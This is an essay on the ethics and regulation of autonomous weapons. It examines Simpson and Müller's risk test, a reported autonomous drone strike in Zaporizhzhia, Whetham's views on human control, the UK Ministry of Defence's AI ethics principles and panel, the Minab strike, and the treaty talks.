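In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) give priority to the people at risk. They were replying to the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who had asked who should be tried for a war crime if an autonomous weapon bombed soldiers who had signalled their surrender. Sparrow argued that the designers built the weapon to behave in ways they could not predict, the commander did not order the attack, and punishing a machine makes no sense. He concluded that nobody would be responsible, and that such weapons are therefore impermissible.

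Simpson and Müller reply with the case of child soldiers. A child may be too young to carry full responsibility for a killing, but the warlord who armed the child is certainly responsible. In the same way, people who send out a machine that lacks the competence to choose targets are responsible for what it does.

They then treat the weapon as an engineered product. Every bridge or drug has a "tolerance level", which is how reliable it must be. If a malaria drug is allowed to cause hallucinations in one patient in 1,000, a single case does not show that the drug has failed. Similarly, one civilian death would not show that an autonomous weapon was impermissible. It might even be permissible to use a weapon that attacked one civilian for every 100 combatants.

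A force that includes autonomous weapons must meet two conditions. It must impose less risk on the enemy's civilians than an all-human force would, and that risk must also be as low as the technology allows.

An obvious complaint is that this is unfair. The attacker's soldiers escape danger altogether, while civilians on the other side face a new kind of machine that they never agreed to. To answer it, Simpson and Müller adapt an example from the philosopher James Lenman. Twenty million people each face a 1 in 500,000 chance of death, so about 40 will die. A government can choose between these policies:

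| Policy | Risk after the policy | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E, but it makes a million people five times as likely to die for the benefit of the rest. Policy G is also unequal, but it makes everyone safer than before. Simpson and Müller, whose slogan is "Regulate; don't ban", argue that autonomous weapons resemble G as long as *r*₂ is lower than *r*₁, and that no one should use them if *r*₂ is higher. They call the relation between *r*₁ and *r*₂ "a deep and difficult question", and expect machines to meet the condition for use most easily where civilians rarely go, such as under water or in air-to-air combat.

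This is a better test than adherence to values because it measures what happens to civilians. Its weakness is that it compares autonomous weapons with an all-human force. Whetham's drone article suggests a tougher comparison, with a remote pilot who has a precise weapon, a small warhead and time to think. An autonomous weapon could be safer for civilians than infantry with artillery support but more dangerous to them than a remotely piloted Reaper. The second condition might rule out such a weapon, but only if keeping a pilot counts as part of what the technology allows.

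The test also measures risk only within a war, so it doesn't address Whetham's worry about how often wars happen. If autonomous weapons cut civilian deaths in each conflict by 30%, total civilian deaths would still rise if states used force 43% more often. Enemark makes the same objection, which Simpson and Müller call serious but do not resolve. Enemark also objects that using human conduct as the benchmark would let machines get worse whenever soldiers did. Simpson and Müller's second condition meets this objection because it requires the lowest feasible risk, however badly soldiers behave.

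### The strike on Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. One drone killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksiy Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpiy, 48. Experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had caused with no human in the loop, according to a New York Times investigation cited in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026).

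Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that the drones carried cameras but no antennas, and that the group of about six that included the fatal one sent no radio signals. Investigators found small Nvidia computers inside. One was unencrypted, so they could examine the terrain images it used for navigation and its code for recognising targets. They believe an operator programmed each drone to fly to a place such as a petrol station, where it picked out its final target, for instance propane tanks, by itself. The findings come from Ukrainian officials and experts, who have an interest in the story. Reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones, but the newspaper's article does not show the one that killed the three civilians.

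Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes an unconfirmed report that Ukrainian drones in a "Terminator mode" killed Russian soldiers near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. The soldiers may not have been the first people to die this way.

People made the first decision in this strike when they chose a petrol station in a city, so the failure was not only one of machine discrimination. Unless the station was supplying the Russians' enemy with fuel or had some other military use, it was a civilian object, and perfect recognition of propane tanks would not have made the attack lawful. Moffett (2026), in *Faster, not wiser*, argues that treating all fuel canisters as targets probably amounts to a war crime, though the civilians themselves were not the target.

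The software may have selected its target correctly by its own standard. According to Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*, the drone hit a wall, as a cruise missile also can, and exploded before it reached the tanks. Moffett says it misjudged its flight path as the three were running for shelter.

The failure of proportionality is clearer. The operator could not know who would be at the station when the drone arrived, and nobody could call it off because it had no antenna. None of the published accounts mentions any function for detecting people nearby or weighing their lives against the value of a propane tank. Even if a commander had set the weights, as Omand's does, the drone would apparently have had no information about bystanders to apply them to.

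One strike is very little evidence under Simpson and Müller's test. The United Nations counted at least 437 civilians killed in Ukraine that July, according to PBS's *Russian drones kill a woman and 9-year-old son at home* (2026), but nobody has published how many of the attacks involved autonomous drones. Without that number, we can't estimate *r*₂, the risk from autonomous drones, and compare it with the risk from piloted ones. A drone that needs no link to a pilot also can't be stopped by jamming that link, so it may reach places that piloted drones can't. Autonomous drones could then kill more people in total even if each attack were less dangerous.

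A pilot watching the video might have seen three people running and turned away. Whetham hoped calm would let pilots make this kind of decision, but it depends on what the pilot wants. In 2025 a UN commission of inquiry found that Russian drone crews around Kherson had deliberately hunted civilians they could see on their screens.

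## What human control requires in practice, and where Whetham stands

Neither Whetham's 2025 evidence to the APPG AI nor his 2019 essay with Payne defines meaningful human control. When asked in 2025 whether Britain should define autonomy, he said yes and recommended focusing on "appropriate human control". We have to piece together how much control he thinks is enough from that evidence and from his policy work, much of which he did with others.

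### What he asked for in 2025

Whetham told the APPG AI that nobody court-martials a military dog. Everyone accepts that the dog acts on its own initiative, yet hardly anyone would put all the blame for a mauling on the dog, its breeder or its trainer. The decision to use the dog and the handler's actions are still open to criticism. Whetham sees no reason to treat AI differently. He said that developers may share the blame in some cases, but accountability stays with commanders and users.

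The analogy is a good answer to Sparrow's claim that nobody would be responsible for what an autonomous weapon did. It is less helpful in deciding whether a particular commander deserves blame. A handler who releases a dog into a crowd, knowing it has bitten strangers before, is plainly at fault. If the dog had behaved perfectly for six years, the handler would be much less at fault. Handlers train for months with one animal, whereas a commander might receive a weapon whose software changed last week, along with a thousand copies that share its faults. Blaming commanders is fair only if they could have known how the weapon was likely to behave, so the analogy leads back to Article 36's demand for predictable technology.

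Whetham doubted that officers have this knowledge. He said that staff officers think they know more about AI than they do, and that the people who make decisions for the armed forces are vulnerable to "snake oil salesmen".

The ministry holds that existing law is "technologically agnostic" and that autonomous weapons need no new rules. Whetham agreed that the law can be sufficient, "but only if we operationalise it properly". Otherwise, he said, it becomes "a comfort blanket rather than a protection". He accepted "a degree of autonomy within certain bounded areas" but did not say how large an area, for how long or against what targets.

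His last worry was about who owns the technology. If a foreign company runs the platforms that British forces depend on, somebody else holds the "off switch". This affects human control because a person on the loop who relies on a rented network to stop a weapon can do so only while the owner keeps the network running.

On this reconstruction, Whetham would let a force use an autonomous weapon within limits the force openly acknowledges, if the people who buy and use the weapon understand it, a commander answers for what it does, and the state controls the systems it runs on.

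### The five principles

The Ministry of Defence published its five AI ethics principles in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* in June 2022: Human-Centricity, Responsibility, Understanding, Bias and Harm Mitigation, and Reliability. According to *The UK's AI Principles*, a page of the teaching tool that Whetham's team built, they apply to all military AI "from battlespace to back office".

Suppose a commander wants to send a weapon like the Harpy to spend two hours searching a stretch of coast for enemy radars. Three of the principles apply most directly to that decision.

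- **Human-Centricity** means weighing the good and bad effects on everyone the system touches. *What does Human Centricity mean in the context of AI development*, another page of the tool, includes civilians, adversaries and society at large. The commander would have to think about the radar crew as well as the families living next to the site, and about whether fishing boats rely on the same radar in fog.
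- **Responsibility** means that people remain accountable for the outcome and that everyone knows who controls the system and who owns the risk. Somebody must have authorised the search, and it must be clear who can call the weapon back and until when.
- **Understanding** means that the people who work with a system can make adequate sense of what it produces. The commander should know which signals the weapon will treat as hostile, how often it gets them wrong and what it does if the radar switches off.

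Bias and Harm Mitigation requires people to look for unintended biases and reduce the harm they cause, and Reliability requires the system to work dependably. None of the five principles sets a time limit on the search, so a commander could argue for two hours or two days under all of them.

The ministry had a chance to be more specific about control when its AI Ethics Advisory Panel first met, on 1 March 2021, to discuss a draft. The panel included Whetham and Richard Moyes, the director of Article 36. Officials asked whether the wording on "context-specific levels of human control" weakened what was then called the Accountability principle. The Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel* (2021) records that Moyes wanted accountability separated from control. Merel Ekelhof, an expert who was on exchange with the US military's AI centre, agreed that each should have its own principle,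 but doubted that control mattered much for systems other than weapons. The legible parts of the minutes attribute no remarks to Whetham, though officials blacked out several passages.

The ministry kept control and accountability together under Responsibility. Moyes had a point, because a person can have one without the other. For example, a general who authorises a weapon to search for targets for a week is accountable for it all week, but may control it only on the first morning.

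### The tool for developers

In spring 2024 the ministry's laboratory, Dstl, invited bids to build an AI ethics training tool. A King's team led by Whetham won the contract, working with the firm Compass Ethics. The Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2024) record that he described the plan to the panel that September. The tool would follow the method of his military ethics playing cards, which by then existed in 12 languages, and would give developers questions to discuss while they could still change a design. King's College London noted, when announcing a public event on the tool, that many engineers who build military AI have no formal training in ethics and know little about military values.

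Whetham showed the panel a nearly finished version in February 2025. The Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) describe it as a tree. The roots are the values of the armed services, the trunk is the five principles, the leaves are questions about applying them, and the fruit are case studies.

The card most relevant to human control, *What does Responsibility mean in the context of AI development*, begins from the idea that humans, "as moral agents", must always be ultimately accountable for how the armed forces use AI. To achieve this, a project must establish clear lines of human control, accountability and risk ownership, and keep them clear for as long as the system is in use.

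Suppose a team is writing the software that lets the radar-hunting weapon recognise its targets. On control, they might ask who can change the list of hostile signals after launch, and how an operator recalls the weapon if the radio link is poor. On accountability, they might ask who answers for a strike on an airport's radar, the officer who launched the weapon or whoever approved the list. On risk ownership, someone must accept that the software misidentifies, say, 2% of signals, and someone must be told if an update raises that to 4%. The engineers could not settle most of this without asking the people who will use the weapon, and asking them before writing the code is much cheaper than asking afterwards.

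The card can prompt this conversation but cannot ensure that people finish it. According to its disclaimer, the tool does not replace a formal risk assessment.

Another card, *What are the core military values*, recommends that AI tools flag actions that are lawful but conflict with military values, and help people raise objections. This is the closest his policy work comes to the story of Admiral Woodward. Whetham and Payne could not see how to build a machine that would doubt as Woodward did, but the card suggests that a machine could at least prompt a person to doubt. A team wrote the card, so it is weak evidence that Whetham himself changed his mind.

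### From principles to duties

When the Ministry of Defence published the principles in 2022, Whetham told King's College London that there was "still much work to do in operationalising" them. The main attempt so far is the ministry-wide rulebook, *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, which requires every team that develops or uses AI to assess the ethical risks.

Dstl designed a toolkit for these assessments and presented it at the same September 2024 meeting as Whetham's tool. It was still unfinished, but worked like this:

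1. The team does a quick first assessment of benefits, risks and possible remedies, using a five-question template and question sheets based on the principles.
2. If any ethical risk scores medium or higher, the team consults specialists and the people affected.
3. If a risk scores high or very high, the project needs approval from someone more senior, with support from ethics experts.
4. The team keeps a log of the risks, the benefits that are supposed to justify them and the steps taken to reduce them.

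By then each of the 18 defence organisations also had a Responsible AI Senior Officer. According to the Ministry of Defence, these officers must ensure their organisation has processes to show that it has dealt with each principle, and a way to pass problems upwards.

This is real progress on accountability because a named person has to sign, but it does less for control. A risk score can move the decision on the radar-hunting weapon to a more senior officer, but that officer still needs some idea of how long a search is too long. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel* (2024) records that in January 2024 members of the panel noted that more work was needed on what "context-appropriate meaningful human control" looks like for different systems. Whetham attended, but the minutes do not attribute the remark to anyone.

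It is also hard to tell whether the duties change what happens in war. The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a report on the senior officers' first efforts, assesses how well organisations have set up their procedures, but not the wider effects of AI. In *Autonomous military targeting* (2026), written for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, Overton criticises the ministry for failing to record civilian harm. Without such records, nobody can check whether a team's predictions about the people affected were accurate.

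### A panel without powers

The panel could advise on all this but, according to the Ministry of Defence, had no authority to make decisions. Mariarosaria Taddeo, an Oxford professor of digital ethics who sat on it with Whetham, has complained that it mostly commented on drafts. The minutes support her account, showing officials presenting papers and members sending in thoughts. The Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel* (2023) records that in April 2023 Taddeo told the panel that AI ethics principles are generally so high-level that people struggle to apply them without guidance. She later proposed a more powerful board that could decide how fully a project must satisfy the ethical requirements, depending on how dangerous it was. The ministry said it was considering the idea.

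Officials had intended the panel to settle into quarterly meetings, which would have meant about 20 by the end of 2025, but it held 11. At the last one, in December 2025, members asked to meet more often, according to the Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025). Whetham is not listed as present.

The ministry has since replaced the panel with an AI Expert Advisory Group, according to Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* (2026). Drone Wars UK, which opposes military AI, sees the removal of the word "ethics" as a sign of the ministry's priorities. It also reports that a new £100 million taskforce to speed up military AI has "exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls". It is not clear whether these exemptions cover the ethical risk assessments.

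### Campaigners and adopters

Article 36 wants international law to require meaningful human control and helped found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty. It does not oppose national procedures like the ministry's. Its *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017) considers how states could strengthen their own weapon reviews to help put a future international rule into practice. But national rules bind only the state that wrote them, and that state can change them.

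Group Captain Andrew Tidmarsh, an RAF strategist who gave evidence beside Whetham in 2025, makes the clearest case for adoption. He would keep human control but move it. He would ask "Is the human in the right part of the loop?", because a person brought in at the wrong moment in a fast decision may add to the danger. He would have people set the aims and limits, decide about escalation and answer for the result. He said machines can follow rules very well but "cannot yet own responsibility".

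His confidence rests partly on his own experiments, in which AI models came closer to British Army values than British Army officers did. BCS credited Whetham with a very similar finding, and its writer probably confused the two witnesses. Colonel Hugh Eaton, the other officer on the panel, said little about control of weapons. He was worried that the government depends on a few American technology companies, a concern Whetham shares.

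| | Article 36 and Stop Killer Robots | Whetham | Tidmarsh and the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is existing law enough? | No, states need a treaty | It can be, if properly put into practice | Yes |
| Should Britain define autonomous weapons? | Yes | Yes | The government has refused; Tidmarsh sees definitions converging abroad |
| Where does human control belong? | In each attack | Around systems with bounded autonomy | Wherever it does most good in the context |
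| Who is accountable? | Commanders, and also those who build and maintain the weapon | Mainly commanders and users | People, since machines cannot yet be |

The gap is sometimes small in practice. Tidmarsh pointed out that researchers for Stop Killer Robots favour requirements that vary with context, including limits on where and how long a weapon operates. All three camps could probably accept a ship's missile defence that switches on for ten minutes in open sea.

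Article 36 and Tidmarsh would disagree about the two-hour search for radars. Article 36 would ask whether the commander knows enough about each place where the weapon might strike to make a legal judgment about that attack. Tidmarsh could be satisfied if the commander had drawn the search area well. Whetham's evidence does not settle the question, because the answer depends on how tightly the autonomy is "bounded". His optimism and his view of the law are closer to Tidmarsh's, although he is nearer to the campaigners in wanting honesty about autonomy.

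### Approval at speed

Having a person approve each target does not guarantee much control either. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab. Drone Wars UK says at least 157 people died, most of them children. The building had once been part of a military site but had been walled off from it for at least nine years. American planners were using Maven, a targeting system that combines intelligence from many sources and recommends targets. People approve the strikes, so Maven is not an autonomous weapon system.

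Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told Bloomberg that staff had to reassess and approve more than a thousand possible targets in days, work that had previously taken weeks or months. They said some staff expected Maven to flag out-of-date information, and some "relied too much" on its AI. This account supports what Whetham and Payne wrote about automation bias more strongly than the Australian experiments with cadets do, although the officials were anonymous and the Pentagon had published no report. It also supports Tidmarsh's point that a person in the loop can be there for show.

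Britain is building its own network, the Digital Targeting Web. General Sir Richard Barrons, a co-author of the 2025 defence review, told MPs in July 2026 that it would help to rank targets and allocate them to weapons, "supervised by clever people". How much control those people have will depend on how many targets each must check in an hour. That summer the Financial Times ran the headline "UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval". Cole and Wilkinson observe in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) that the new government has since increased its commitment to military AI.

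### The treaty talks

The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had called for a treaty by 2026 to ban lethal autonomous weapons that function without human control. At the final preparatory meeting of that year's talks in Geneva, the larger military states weakened the draft text and removed key elements, according to reports cited by Drone Wars UK. The next step was the November 2026 review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which the talks take place. The convention's members decide by consensus, so one state can block a new rule.

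Britain was pursuing measures other than a treaty on autonomous weapons. In October 2026 an MP asked how the government was working with other countries to regulate military AI. In a reply published in UK Parliament's *Armed Conflict* (2026), the minister mentioned a UN resolution, a series of international summits on responsible military AI, and work with NATO, but not a treaty on autonomous weapons.

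Whetham took no position on a treaty in either the 2019 essay or the 2025 evidence. His view that existing law can be sufficient does not show whether he would want one. Someone who thinks the law needs putting into practice could want a treaty to do that, or could think a national rulebook would do it sooner. He also did not say whether he would support the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Sitting on a panel with Moyes did not commit him to Moyes's views or to the ministry's.

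### Schwarz's objection

In 2026 Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, objected to asking only how weapons can be made compliant. Anyone who starts with that question has already accepted that armed forces will have the weapons, and can only recommend better engineering or better paperwork. In an earlier paper, *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, she had written about the desire for ever more autonomy in weapons.

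The objection applies to much of Whetham's policy work. Developers use his cards when they already have a project, and a risk assessment requires something to assess. Members of the ethics panel raised a similar concern in December 2025, when Whetham was apparently absent. They feared that human judgment will gradually count for less if ethical and legal checks increasingly rely on systems designed around machine requirements.

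Whetham has not replied to Schwarz in print. The best reply that can be reconstructed from his other work has three parts. First, he and Payne expected autonomous weapons to arrive whatever ethicists thought, and if they are right, those who refuse to discuss the design leave it to people who care less. Second, asking how a weapon could comply can show that it can't. If no commander can understand a weapon well enough to answer for it, then by Whetham's own standards nobody should use it. Third, he has already raised the wider question, since his 2015 article on drones was partly about whether a weapon that keeps its users out of danger makes governments too ready to fight.

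The second part is the most important, and it needs an institution that can refuse approval, which the ethics panel never could. Under JSP 936, a senior officer can withhold approval from a high-risk project, but a published case of an officer doing so would be far more persuasive than the rule. The Human-Centricity principle extends to effects on society, so it is broad enough to cover whether a weapon would make war more likely. But a project team is badly placed to judge that and has strong reasons not to raise the question.
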